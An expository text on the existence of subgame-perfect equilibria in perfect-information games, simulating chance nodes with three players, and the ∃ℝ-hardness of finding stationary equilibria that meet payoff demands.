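With memory, the players on the three-player cycle could reach not only a Nash equilibrium but a subgame-perfect one. Memory does not always achieve that much. Solan and Vieille (2003), in *Deterministic multi-player Dynkin games*, describe a two-player game that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, whatever the players remember and however they randomise. Ummels gives it these payoffs:

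| Vertex | Who moves | Passing leads to | Payoffs if the owner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | 2 | (1/2, 0) |
| 2 | player 2 | 1 | (1, 1/2) |

Play starts at vertex 1. If both players pass forever, the payoffs are (0, 1).

Player 1 wants the game to end, preferably with player 2 leaving. Player 2 wants it to go on forever, but would rather leave than see player 1 leave. This is the mechanics' game with different numbers, and player 2 is the mechanic who wants to save money. Doubling all the payoffs and then subtracting 2 from player 2's gives (1, −2) if player 1 leaves, (2, −1) if player 2 leaves and (0, 0) if play never ends.

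### Why no strategies work

The token can only go round the loop, so a history amounts to the number of passes so far. Each player's strategy is therefore a list of probabilities, one for each visit. Suppose that two such lists form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Let $a_k$ be the probability that player 1 passes at the $k$-th visit to vertex 1, and let

$$x_k = a_k\, a_{k+1}\, a_{k+2} \cdots$$

be the probability that player 1 passes then and at every later visit. If player 2 always passes, $x_k$ is the probability that play never ends.

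Suppose first that $x_k > 1/2$ for some $k$.

1. After player 1's $k$-th visit, player 2 can get more than 1/2 by always passing, while leaving pays exactly 1/2. So player 2 always passes.
2. Player 1 then gets 1/2 only by leaving at some point, which happens with probability $1 - x_k$. Player 1's expected payoff at the $k$-th visit is therefore below 1/4, but leaving at once would pay 1/2.

Now suppose that $x_k \le 1/2$ for every $k$.

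1. Player 1 must have some chance of leaving at infinitely many visits. Otherwise, $x_k$ would be 1 after the last such visit.
2. Consider player 2's turn just before one of these visits, say the $k$-th. Leaving pays player 2 1/2. If player 2 passes, player 1 may leave, which pays player 2 nothing. Even if player 1 passes, player 2 can expect at most 1/2, because leaving later pays no more than that and never leaving pays $x_{k+1} \le 1/2$. Passing is therefore worth at most $a_k/2$, which is less than 1/2, so player 2 leaves with certainty.
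3. Take two successive visits at which player 1 might leave. If player 1 passes at the earlier one, player 2 will leave before the later one, and player 1 will get 1. Leaving at the earlier visit pays only 1/2, so player 1 should not have risked it.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. Player 2 will leave only if player 1 is likely to leave soon, but player 1 has no reason to leave if player 2 is certain to leave.

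### Nash equilibria with empty threats

The game does have Nash equilibria. In one of them, player 1 leaves at every visit and player 2 always passes, so the payoffs are (1/2, 0). Player 1 cannot gain by passing, because player 2 would never leave, and player 2 cannot gain by changing strategy, because player 2 never gets to move. But player 2's threat to pass is not credible, because if the token did reach vertex 2, player 2 would get 1/2 by leaving and nothing by passing it back to player 1, who would then leave.

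In another equilibrium the payoffs are (1, 1/2). Player 1 passes at the first visit but plans to leave at every later one, and player 2 always leaves. Here player 1's threat is the empty one, because if the token came back, player 1 would do better to pass again and let player 2 leave.

### A threat with a small probability

An approximate equilibrium is possible if player 1 makes the threat weak enough. Let player 1 leave with probability $\varepsilon$ at each visit, while player 2 always leaves. From vertex 1, player 1 gets

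$$\varepsilon \cdot \tfrac12 + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 = 1 - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

No strategy could give player 1 more than 1, so player 1 could gain at most $\varepsilon/2$ by deviating, which is 0.05 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Player 2 could gain nothing by deviating. Passing $n$ times before leaving would give player 2 an expected payoff of only $(1-\varepsilon)^n/2$, and passing forever would give 0, because player 1 would eventually leave with probability 1. The strategies are stationary, so the same calculation applies after every history. They therefore form a subgame-perfect $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for arbitrarily small $\varepsilon > 0$.

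In *Subgame perfection in recursive perfect information games*, Kuipers, Flesch and colleagues (2020) distinguish two reasons why an equilibrium may have to be approximate. In some games, every move the players might make is nearly as good as their best one. In this game, player 1 must sometimes make a clearly worse move, and the expected loss is small only because the move is rare.

One objection is that a player who randomly draws "leave" may refuse to leave. *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon* (Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues, 2014) therefore also considers a stronger condition, that every move played with positive probability must be nearly optimal. It proves that no equilibrium of this game meets that condition when epsilon is small. Player 1 can count on almost 1 by passing, so the condition forbids even a tiny chance of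 leaving for 1/2. But then player 2 could safely pass forever.

### The part that endless play has in the failure

Suppose player 1 always passes and player 2 always leaves. Player 1 gets 1, the highest possible payoff. Player 2 gets 1/2, however many times they pass before leaving, and could do better only by passing forever.

These strategies are a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that after any history, no player can gain by deviating finitely many times. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) notes that such an equilibrium always exists in a game without chance nodes on a finite graph if payoffs depend only on the long run. If a game can last at most a fixed number of moves, players can deviate only finitely many times, so the weak and ordinary conditions are equivalent.

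By the ordinary standard, player 2 could gain 1/2 by deviating, and the players cannot reduce the possible gain below that without randomisation. If player 1 plans to leave at infinitely many visits, player 2 must leave before each of them, and player 1 would gain 1/2 by passing instead. If player 1 eventually stops leaving, player 2 will pass forever, and player 1 would gain 1/2 by leaving.

The game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium because player 2's payoff jumps upwards when play never ends. A play that ends after a million passes gives player 2 at most 1/2, but endless play gives 1. *Lower-semicontinuous* payoffs rule out such upward jumps, and *Perfect-Information Games with Lower-Semicontinuous Payoffs* (2010) proves that games with bounded payoffs of this type always have a subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium without randomisation. Player 1's payoff also jumps, but downwards, which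 lower semicontinuity allows.

Discounting removes both jumps. In the version that pays (1, −2), (2, −1) and (0, 0), Kuipers and colleagues find exactly one stationary equilibrium. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 1/2, each player leaves with probability

$$\frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma(2-\gamma)}$$

at each visit, which is about 0.02 when $\gamma = 0.99$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, both probabilities approach 0. In the limit nobody ever leaves, and this is not an equilibrium because player 1 would rather leave. The discounted equilibrium is also wasteful. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, about half the plays end with player 1 leaving, although both players would prefer player 2 to leave.

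The approximate equilibrium avoids most of this waste, and players who discount future payoffs can use it too if they are patient enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, leaving at once is still best for player 2 if the discount factor is at least about 0.95.

### Games that are simply won or lost

The payoff of 1/2 is essential to the example. Ummels proves that a game without chance nodes always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies if every play is either a win or a loss for each player. This holds for any Borel objectives, even on an infinite graph.

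The proof removes moves that would give up a certain win. For each player, it takes the histories after which that player can force a win against all the others combined, and deletes every edge at those histories that the player's winning strategy does not use. These deletions may let other players force a win after more histories, so the process repeats until nothing changes. In the remaining game, after any history, each player can either force a win or the others can force that player to lose.

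Each player follows a winning strategy wherever they have one, and the others punish a deviator by forcing that player to lose. The punishers use only the remaining edges, so they never give up a win of their own. In the loop game, however, a player who can secure a payoff of 1/2 may still hope for 1, and may have to give up that hope to carry out a threat.

To express the loop game using only payoffs of 0 and 1, we have to replace each payoff of 1/2 with a coin toss. So two coin tosses are enough to make the theorem fail, even though each can happen only after the last decision.

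For parity objectives on a finite graph without chance nodes, Ummels reduces computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium to solving two-player parity games, so computing an equilibrium takes polynomial time with the algorithm by Lu, Xiao and Fang.

### When no terminal is worse than endless play

In *Subgame Perfection in Positive Recursive Games with Perfect Information*, Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues (2010) prove that a terminal-reward game with no negative rewards has a subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium for every positive epsilon, even with chance nodes. If there are no chance nodes, the game has an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium. Both results hold for any number of players, and neither kind of equilibrium requires randomisation.

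The method assigns each vertex a claim, which is the least its owner will accept when the token is there. A plan is acceptable if it ends the game with probability 1 and gives every player at least their claim whenever they have to move. All claims start at 0. The method then raises each claim to the most the owner can get by choosing an edge if everyone then follows the acceptable plan that is worst for the owner. As claims rise, fewer plans remain acceptable, which may raise the claims again.

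On the three-player cycle, leaving gives the owner 1/3, so every claim soon rises to 1/3. Two acceptable plans then start at vertex 2: either player 2 leaves, or player 2 passes and player 3 leaves. The second plan gives player 1 nothing, so player 1 cannot justify a claim above 1/3 by passing to vertex 2, and the claims stay at 1/3.

They lead to the familiar equilibrium in which players leave after an even number of passes. If player 1 should leave but passes, the players switch to the second plan.

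Such threats are credible because each new plan gives the players who carry it out at least what they claim. A player cannot gain by deviating any finite number of times. A player who prevents the game from ending gets 0, and every terminal reward is at least 0.

Without chance nodes, only finitely many payoffs are possible. The claims stop rising after at most $n(n-1)$ rounds in a game with $n$ vertices, and the whole calculation takes polynomial time. With chance nodes, the claims might keep rising by ever smaller amounts. In that case, the proof starts from a very late round and moves on to the next round's claims after each departure. It allows an error each time, but the errors shrink fast enough for their sum to stay below epsilon.

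### Terminals of any sign

In the loop game, rising claims show that no equilibrium without randomisation exists. Brice's negotiation function is a version of the method that also takes endless departures into account. With the original payoffs, it works as follows:

1. Each player can secure 1/2 by leaving, so both claims are 1/2.
2. From vertex 2, the only plays that satisfy both claims end with player 2 leaving. Player 1 can therefore count on getting 1 by passing, and player 1's claim rises to 1.
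3. Player 1 will now never settle for leaving. Player 2 can pass forever and get 1, so player 2's claim rises to 1 as well.
4. No play gives both players 1.

To restore an approximate equilibrium, one player must be able to threaten another who would like play to go on forever. Kuipers, Flesch and colleagues (2014), in *Subgame-perfection in recursive perfect information games, where each player controls one state*, a manuscript that a journal published in 2016, incorporate such threats into the method. They prove that a subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium exists for terminal rewards of any sign if there are no chance nodes, each player owns one vertex, and every owner can end the game from there. After a departure, the players may follow a new plan only if at least one of these conditions holds:

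- The deviator does not move again under the plan, or the plan itself never ends.
- The deviator's claim is positive, so that endless play would be worse for the deviator than the plan.
- Another player, whom the token would meet if the deviator kept repeating the departure, can switch to an acceptable plan that gives both of them less than they claim.

In the last case, the other player makes the switch with a small probability each time the deviator tries again. A deviator who never gives up will eventually suffer the punishment. The punisher dislikes it too, so has no reason to use it more often than planned. In the loop game, player 1 is the punisher and leaving is the punishment.

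The 2020 paper by Kuipers and colleagues extends the theorem to players who own any number of vertices, but still excludes chance nodes and requires that every owner can end the game. The claims stop changing after finitely many steps, and the same calculation gives an equilibrium for every epsilon, with only the probability of carrying out a threat changing. After each departure, the players need at most one random draw to decide whether to carry out the threat, and they remember only the latest departure and the result of the draw.

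One of the paper's examples places a third player between the two players of the loop game. Every pass now goes to player 3, who can send the token to either of the others or end the game, which player 3 likes least. If player 2 passes instead of leaving, player 3 must not send the token back, because the two of them could then pass it back and forth forever. Player 3 has to send it to player 1 instead, the only player who can threaten player 2. When the token comes from player 1, player 3 sends it to player 2. Player 3's choice therefore depends on where the token came from.

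### When a threat takes forever to carry out

In 2014, Flesch and colleagues showed that even approximate subgame-perfect equilibria can fail to exist under more general payoffs. Their example fits on a graph with two vertices and no terminals. At each vertex, the owner either keeps the token for another turn or passes it to the other player. With the payoffs rescaled to match the loop game, they are:

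| What happens in the long run | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| player 1 eventually keeps the token forever | (1/2, 0) |
| player 2 eventually keeps the token forever | (1, 1/2) |
| the token changes hands infinitely often | (0, 1) |

Player 1's threat is now to keep the token forever instead of leaving. Player 1 could carry out the threat in the loop game with one unlikely move, but this one takes infinitely many moves, and player 1 can abandon it at any of them.

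With these payoffs, no subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium exists for any epsilon below 1/14. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Player 1 can always secure 1/2 by keeping the token. If player 2 were very unlikely ever to keep it for good, player 1 would have to be very likely to do so. Player 2 would then get almost nothing, and would rather keep the token for 1/2.
2. After every history, there is therefore at least a fixed positive probability that player 2 will eventually keep the token. It follows that play settles with one of the players with probability 1.
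3. Player 2 can secure 1/2, so play must nearly always settle with player 2 once player 2 has the token. Player 1 can pass it there, and so must expect nearly 1 after every history.
4. The probability that player 1 keeps the token for good is then small after every history. If there were any real chance of this, it would become almost certain after some histories, so the probability must be exactly 0.
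5. Player 2 can therefore always pass, and the token will change hands infinitely often. This gives player 2 a payoff of 1, so in the supposed equilibrium player 2 must get nearly 1 and player 1 nearly 0. That contradicts the third step.

The game does have a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (1, 1/2). Player 1 passes the token at the start, player 2 keeps it, and player 1 threatens to keep it forever if it comes back. Flesch and Solan prove that every stochastic game with bounded Borel payoffs has strategies that, after every history, give each player at least the lowest payoff to which the others could hold that player, up to epsilon. These strategies need not be best responses to one another.

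Flesch and Predtetchinski (2016), in *Subgame-perfect ϵ-equilibria in perfect information games with sigma-discrete discontinuities*, give a condition for existence based on the set of plays at which payoffs are discontinuous. On a finite graph, the condition holds when this set is countable and fails when it is uncountable. In the loop game, the payoffs are discontinuous only at the endless play. In the 2014 game, they are discontinuous at every play, since any finite history can still lead to all three outcomes. For any uncountable set of plays, there is a game whose payoffs are discontinuous only within that set and that has no subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium when epsilon is small.

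### Open questions on finite graphs

The 2014 game does not settle the question for long-run averages, because its payoffs cannot be written as long-run averages. If they could, the players could bring the running averages close to (1, 1/2), then close to (0, 1), and keep alternating forever. No play of the 2014 game corresponds to this alternation, because every play has one of three definite outcomes.

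In November 2026, Brice still listed as open the question of whether, if players may randomise, every mean-payoff game without chance nodes on a finite graph has a subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium for every positive epsilon. In the known examples, having a player carry out a threat with a tiny probability is enough to produce such an equilibrium. Brice suggests that a new version of the negotiation function could account for these threats and lead to a proof. Kuipers and colleagues had already hypothesised that the answer is yes for all finite perfect-information games with long-run average payoffs, including those with chance nodes.

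Games with chance nodes and non-negative terminal rewards have approximate equilibria, but it appears to be unknown whether they always have an exact one. Flesch and colleagues found an exact equilibrium without randomisation in every example they analysed. A general proof along the same lines would have to show that the claims settle at values the method no longer raises, and that a worst acceptable plan exists for each player.

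## Replacing a chance node with the choices of three players

With one chance node at the start, the three-player cycle has no stationary equilibrium, and a win-or-lose game with only two coin tosses can lack a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But players can randomise too, so perhaps a player could make the random choice instead.

Suppose a player replaces a chance node that leads to A and B with probability 1/4 each and to C with probability 1/2. A player who prefers one of the outcomes will choose it every time. An indifferent player might use the right probabilities, but has no reason to prefer them to any others. The replacement therefore needs other players whose choices lower this player's payoff when the probabilities are wrong.

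### Two opponents who take turns

The choices of two opposed players cannot replace a chance node. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues derive this in *Randomness for Free* (2010) from a theorem by Donald Martin. In a game without chance nodes where both players see everything and exactly one of them wins, every vertex has value 0 or 1. A coin toss that decides the game has value 1/2, so no graph without chance nodes can replace it, however the players randomise. Chance nodes also seem to make such games harder to solve. If one player tries to reach a terminal and the other tries to prevent it, the game takes linear time to solve without chance nodes, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that works for any number of chance nodes.

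Simultaneous moves make the replacement easy. To draw A, B or C with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, two players each pick a number from 0 to 3, and 4 is subtracted from the sum if it is 4 or more. A result of 0 leads to A, 1 leads to B, and 2 or 3 leads to C. If one player picks all four numbers with equal probability, all four results are equally likely whatever the other does, so either player alone can guarantee the right probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues use this method to remove chance nodes from games with simultaneous moves. It also works if the players take turns but the second cannot see the first one's number. It fails with perfect information, because the second player sees that number and can choose the outcome.

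### One player draws and two can leave

Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, found a replacement that works with perfect information, but it takes three players and a payoff demand. Hansen and Sølvsten later modified it. For the draw above, their version has six player vertices in two stages:

| Stage | Vertex | Who moves | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
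| first | 1 | player 2 | leave with payoffs (0, 1/2, 0), or go on to 2 |
| first | 2 | player 3 | leave with payoffs (0, 0, 1/2), or go on to 3 |
| first | 3 | player 1 | choose A, or pass on to 4 |
| second | 4 | player 2 | leave with payoffs (0, 1/3, 0), or go on to 5 |
| second | 5 | player 3 | leave with payoffs (0, 0, 2/3), or go on to 6 |
| second | 6 | player 1 | choose B, or pass on to C |

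Outcomes A and B each give the payoffs (1, 1, 0), and C gives (1, 0, 1). Player 1 makes the draw and gets 1 from any of the three outcomes, but nothing if another player leaves. Player 2 wants the draw to end at A or B, and player 3 wants it to end at C.

Suppose player 1 passes on with probability 3/4 at vertex 3 and with probability 2/3 at vertex 6. The outcomes then have the required probabilities:

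$$P(A) = \tfrac14, \qquad P(B) = \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac14, \qquad P(C) = \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac12.$$

At the start, players 2 and 3 each expect 1/2, which is what they would get by leaving. At the second stage they expect 1/3 and 2/3, which is again what they would get by leaving. If neither leaves, player 1 gets 1, the highest possible payoff. Nobody can gain by changing strategy, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

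Now suppose player 1 passes on with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3 at the second stage. At vertex 5, player 3 expects only 1/2, so leaves for 2/3, and player 1 gets 0 from the second stage. If nothing else changed, player 1 would still get 1 whenever the first stage ended at A, which happens a quarter of the time. But the other players' best responses change as well:

- Player 2 moves before player 3 at the second stage. Since player 3 is going to leave, player 2 would get nothing by going on and leaves first for 1/3.
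- Player 3 now gets nothing from the second stage, and so leaves at vertex 2 for 1/2.
- Player 2 would get nothing by going on from vertex 1, and leaves there for 1/2.

Player 1 then gets 0 in every play. An error in the other direction is no better, because if player 1 passed on with probability 3/4 at the second stage, player 2 would expect only 1/4 there and would leave to get 1/3.

Players 2 and 3 never see player 1's probabilities and must decide before each draw whether to leave, so they cannot tell from a single play whether player 1 is using the wrong probabilities. The argument is only that the wrong probabilities cannot be part of an equilibrium in which players 2 and 3 both stay.

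### The exact statement

The same method works for any number of outcomes. Suppose the first $n$ outcomes should have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and the last should have the remaining probability $r$. Let

$$R_k = 1 - p_1 - \dots - p_{k-1}$$

be the probability that a correct draw gets as far as stage $k$. Player 1 should pass on from that stage with probability $R_{k+1}/R_k$. By leaving there, player 3 gets $r/R_k$ or player 2 gets $1 - r/R_k$. In the example, $R_1 = 1$, $R_2 = 3/4$ and $R_3 = r = 1/2$. (Hansen and Sølvsten number the stages in the opposite order.)

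Their lemma assumes that $r > 0$ and that the game stops at each outcome, with payoffs (1, 0, 1) at the last and (1, 1, 0) at the others. It states that in every stationary Nash equilibrium in which player 1 receives payoff 1, play reaches the $k$-th outcome with probability exactly $p_k$, for every $k$ from 1 to $n$. The proof has four steps:

1. Player 1 gets 0 if anyone leaves and never gets more than 1. An expected payoff of 1 therefore means that the others leave with probability 0.
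2. Player 3 could get a positive payoff by leaving, and otherwise gets a reward only at the last outcome. Play must therefore reach the last outcome with positive probability, and so must reach every stage.
3. From any stage onwards, the expected payoffs of players 2 and 3 add up to 1. The payoffs they could get by leaving also add up to 1. Neither player can expect less than their payoff for leaving, so both must expect exactly that.
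4. The probability of reaching the last outcome from stage $k$ is therefore $r/R_k$. Dividing this by the same probability for stage $k+1$ gives $R_{k+1}/R_k$ as the probability that player 1 passes on.

The third step shows why two players have to watch the draw. Player 3 alone could only keep the last outcome from being too rare, and player 2 alone could only keep it from being too common.

### Why the conditions matter

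Without the condition on player 1's payoff, the game has other equilibria. In one, which is even subgame-perfect, player 1 always chooses A at vertex 3 and B at vertex 6, and the other two players leave whenever they can. Player 2 then ends the game at vertex 1 with payoffs (0, 1/2, 0).

There are also equilibria in between. When player 1 draws correctly, player 2 is indifferent at vertex 1 and may leave there with any probability. If player 2 leaves with probability 1/2, the payoffs are (1/2, 1/2, 1/4), and A, B and C have probabilities 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. The proportions are right, but half the plays never reach an outcome. Player 1's equilibrium payoff can be any number from 0 to 1, and even if we require it to be 0.99, player 2 can still leave in one play out of a hundred.

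The last outcome must have positive probability because the other probabilities are measured against it. Suppose we want A and B to have probability 1/2 each and C to have probability 0. Player 2 would then get 1 by leaving at either stage, and player 3 would get 0 by leaving. This would force player 1 to avoid C, but any split between A and B would be an equilibrium, since both outcomes give player 2 a payoff of 1 and player 3 a payoff of 0.

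In the small game, every strategy is stationary, because only one history leads to each vertex. The restriction to stationary strategies matters when the draw is part of a larger game and the token can reach it by several routes. A chance node uses the same probabilities after every history, but a player with memory could use the correct probabilities while everyone follows the plan and different ones to punish someone who departs from it. Histories that begin with such a departure have probability 0 in the equilibrium, so the lemma's argument does not apply to them. Stationary strategies prevent this kind of punishment because their probabilities must be the same on every route.

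Ummels and Wojtczak give another three-player game in which such a threat raises player 1's equilibrium payoff. Players 2 and 3 can let the game end at a terminal that pays only player 1, or either of them can send the token to player 1, who then decides which of the two to reward. If player 1 remembers who sent the token and rewards the other one, neither gains by sending it. A stationary strategy for player 1 cannot depend on who sent the token, so at least one of them would gain by sending it. Player 1 therefore gets 1 in an equilibrium with memory but 0 in any stationary equilibrium.

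### Why the original version had negative rewards

Ummels and Wojtczak designed their version for equally likely outcomes. For three outcomes, player 1 passes on with probability 2/3 and then with probability 1/2. If the other two players leave, they again get what they would expect from a correct draw, but player 1 gets a negative payoff. The payoff demand for player 1 is 0 instead of 1.

In their larger game, the outcomes of the draw lead to parts of the graph with cycles, where play can continue forever with payoff 0. Requiring player 1 to receive at least 0 rules out the exits but still allows endless play, provided that player 1's payoffs at the ordinary terminals are also 0.

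Adding 1 to all of player 1's terminal rewards would make endless play, which still gives 0, as bad for player 1 as an exit that previously gave −1. A demand of 1 would exclude endless play, while a lower demand could let the other players leave some of the time.

The shift is harmless because a game without cycles has no endless plays. Hansen and Sølvsten can therefore use only non-negative rewards. When they later attach a part with a cycle, they subtract the payoff demands from the terminal rewards again. A player who made a draw for a reward of 1 now gets 0 from the outcomes and −1 from the exits.

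### What the replacement can and cannot do

The construction turns some questions about games with chance nodes into questions about deterministic games. Hansen and Sølvsten use it to show that removing chance nodes does not make it easier to decide whether a stationary equilibrium can meet given payoff demands. They first add a last outcome with probability 1/2 to each draw and adjust the other payoffs and the demands to match. Then they apply the construction to each chance node and demand that the player who makes the draw get their highest possible payoff.

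Replacing a chance node this way adds players to the game, because the three who carry out a draw need payoffs of their own and the existing players can't simply take over their roles. The main game of Hansen and Sølvsten grows from 7 players to 13. A play of that game passes through at most two draws, so one group of three can handle the first draw and another can handle all the possible second draws. A simpler game with a single draw grows from two players to five.

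This does not make chance nodes redundant. A chance node has the right probabilities whatever the players want, but the replacement produces them only in equilibria that meet the extra payoff demand. The new game can have many other equilibria, as the small example shows, so a method that accepts any equilibrium might find one in which player 2 leaves at once.

The construction also needs fractional payoffs at the exits, and replacing these with coin tosses would bring back chance nodes. Both pairs of authors instead use mean-payoff games, in which a cycle of three vertices with rewards 1, 0 and 0 has a long-run average of 1/3. These games therefore need neither chance nodes nor fractional rewards.

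Finally, player 1 has to randomise. Without randomisation, a play of the small game that reached an outcome would give either player 2 or player 3 nothing, and that player would have left earlier. Every equilibrium in pure strategies therefore gives player 1 a payoff of 0.

If no player may randomise, a terminal-reward game without chance nodes has only one play for each choice of strategies, so the only possible payoffs are those of the terminals and of endless play. Ummels and Wojtczak show that, for these games, one can decide in polynomial time whether some equilibrium without randomisation meets given payoff demands. They also prove that no algorithm can answer the same question in every case for games with chance nodes.

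## A game that encodes equations: how hard it is to find an equilibrium

How hard it is to find an equilibrium depends on which kind one wants. One might accept any Nash equilibrium, require a stationary one, or require one that meets payoff demands that exclude outcomes like the greedy philosophers'. When payoffs depend only on the long run, finding some Nash equilibrium is about as hard as computing the values of two-player games. Finding a stationary equilibrium or one that meets payoff demands can be much harder.

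Hansen and Sølvsten constructed a seven-player game whose graph has no cycles, so backward induction quickly finds an equilibrium. But deciding whether the game has a stationary equilibrium that meets certain payoff demands is much harder, because it requires deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers.

### Two equations as a game

Take the equations

$$x_1^2 - x_2^2 = 0, \qquad x_1 + x_2 = 1,$$

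whose only solution is $x_1 = x_2 = 1/2$. In the game, the unknowns are probabilities that player 1 chooses. Player 1 owns two vertices, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and at each of them picks one of two terminals. At $v_i$, player 1 gives a payoff of 1 to players 2 and 4 with probability $x_i$, and otherwise gives 1 to players 3 and 5. Player 1 gets nothing either way, and so has no reason to prefer one value of $x_i$ to another.

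Another part of the graph multiplies two unknowns. There is one copy of it for each pair $(i, j)$:

| Vertex | Who moves | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 2 | leave for $v_i$, or go on |
| 2 | player 3 | leave for $v_i$, or go on |
| 3 | player 1 | go on, or stop with a payoff of 1 to players 1 and 3 |
| 4 | player 4 | leave for $v_j$, or go on |
| 5 | player 5 | leave for $v_j$, or go on |
| 6 | player 1 | stop with 1 to players 1, 2 and 4 and a prize of 1 that players 6 and 7 share, or stop with 1 to players 1, 2 and 5 |

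Suppose player 1 continues from vertex 3 with probability $y$. If nobody leaves, player 2 gets $y$ and player 3 gets $1-y$. By leaving for $v_i$, player 2 would get $x_i$ and player 3 would get $1-x_i$. If $y$ is below $x_i$, player 2 does better by leaving, and if $y$ is above $x_i$, player 3 does. Player 1 gets nothing when anyone leaves, so can get a payoff of 1 only if $y = x_i$. Players 4 and 5 force player 1 to use $x_j$ at vertex 6 in the same way. The token therefore reaches the prize with probability $x_i x_j$.

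The three players who replaced a chance node used the same kind of threat, but the payoff for leaving was fixed. Here, player 1 sets that payoff at another vertex, which forces player 1 to use the same probability in both places.

Players 6 and 7 check the equation. Before any multiplication starts, player 6 and then player 7 can leave for a payoff of 1/8, which gives everyone else nothing. If both stay, a chance node picks one of the four pairs with probability 1/4 each. The coefficient of $x_i x_j$ in the equation determines how players 6 and 7 share the prize:

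| Pair | Coefficient | Player 6's share | Player 7's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (2, 2) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If nobody leaves, their expected payoffs are

$$U_6 = \tfrac14\left(x_1^2 + x_1x_2\right), \qquad U_7 = \tfrac14\left(x_1x_2 + x_2^2\right).$$

When $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, these payoffs simplify to $x_1/4$ and $x_2/4$. At $(1/2, 1/2)$ both players get 1/8, which is also what they would get by leaving. At $(0.6, 0.4)$ player 6 gets 0.15 but player 7 gets 0.1, so player 7 leaves to get 0.125. The two payoffs add up to 1/4, so both players are willing to stay only if each gets 1/8.

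For a general equation $q(x) = 0$ in $n$ unknowns, where every term of $q$ is a number times a product of two unknowns, the payoffs are

$$U_6 = \frac{(x_1 + \dots + x_n)^2 + q(x)}{2n^2}, \qquad U_7 = \frac{(x_1 + \dots + x_n)^2 - q(x)}{2n^2},$$

and leaving pays $1/(2n^2)$. If the unknowns add up to 1, player 6 stays only if $q(x) \ge 0$ and player 7 only if $q(x) \le 0$.

### What the payoff demands do

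A chance node at the start sends the token to $v_1$ or $v_2$ with probability 1/4 each, and to player 6's first vertex with probability 1/2. Players 1, 2 and 3 each demand an expected payoff of 1/2, and the others demand nothing.

Player 1 gets nothing at $v_1$ and $v_2$. To average 1/2, player 1 must get 1 whenever the token starts at player 6's vertex, so nobody may leave. Player 2's expected payoff is then $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and player 3's is $1-(x_1+x_2)/2$, so both demands are met only if $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. Any stationary equilibrium that meets the demands gives a solution of both equations. Conversely, if player 1 plays according to a solution, nobody gains by leaving. For several equations, the game has one copy of the checking part for each, and chance picks one of the copies.

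Without the demands, an equilibrium is easy to find. Player 1 can set $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and always go on. Nobody gains by leaving, but player 3 gets 0.

The equilibrium also has to be stationary. Consider $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, which have no solution in real numbers. With memory, player 1 can still meet all the demands:

- For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1), player 1 always goes on and awards the prize. For the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), player 1 always stops at vertex 3.
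- If someone leaves for $v_1$ or $v_2$, player 1 picks the terminal that gives that player nothing. If the token comes straight from the start, player 1 tosses a fair coin.

No player gains by leaving. Players 6 and 7 each get 1/4 from the checking part, and players 1, 2 and 3 each get 1/2 overall. Player 1 no longer has to be consistent.

### The existential theory of the reals

Hansen and Sølvsten's game can represent far more than this one pair of equations. A new unknown can stand for a product, so $x^3 = 2$ becomes $y = x^2$ and $xy = 2$. When the unknowns add up to 1, one can also multiply constants and single unknowns by their sum without changing their value. For example, $x_1^2 = 1/2$ becomes

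$$x_1^2 - \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 = 0,$$

which has the form the game needs. In the resulting game, player 1 must use the probability $x_1 = 1/\sqrt2$, although all the payoffs and chance probabilities are rational.

The existential theory of the reals is the set of true statements of the form "there are real numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ such that…", followed by any combination of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that a computer can translate into such statements in polynomial time. A problem is ∃ℝ-complete if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Hansen and Sølvsten prove that deciding whether a game has a stationary equilibrium that meets given payoff demands is ∃ℝ-complete.

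*Beyond Bits* (2026) describes ∃ℝ as the real-number analogue of NP. Every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a short proof, but the natural proof that equations have a solution is the solution itself, whose digits may go on forever. ∃ℝ contains NP, and John Canny showed in 1988 that it lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size.

Meiburg's *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) improved this upper bound by proving that ∃ℝ lies in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, which is contained in PSPACE. ChatGPT wrote almost all of the proof. The first level of the hierarchy consists of questions such as whether more than half of exponentially many candidates pass an easy test. At each higher level, the test may use answers from the level below. In October 2026, OpenAI published a similar proof that gives a weaker bound, the twenty-sixth level.

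To see why the equilibrium question belongs to ∃ℝ, one can write the definition of an equilibrium as a system of equations and inequalities. Ummels and Wojtczak use three kinds of unknowns: the probability $\alpha_{vw}$ of moving from $v$ to $w$, player $i$'s expected payoff $z^i_v$ from $v$, and an upper bound $r^i_v$ on what player $i$ could get from $v$ by changing strategy. For non-negative terminal rewards, the bounds satisfy $r^i_v \ge 0$ and

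$$r^i_v \ge r^i_w \ \text{ for every edge from } v \text{ to } w, \text{ if player } i \text{ owns } v, \qquad r^i_v = \sum_w \alpha_{vw}\, r^i_w \ \text{ at all other non-terminal vertices.}$$

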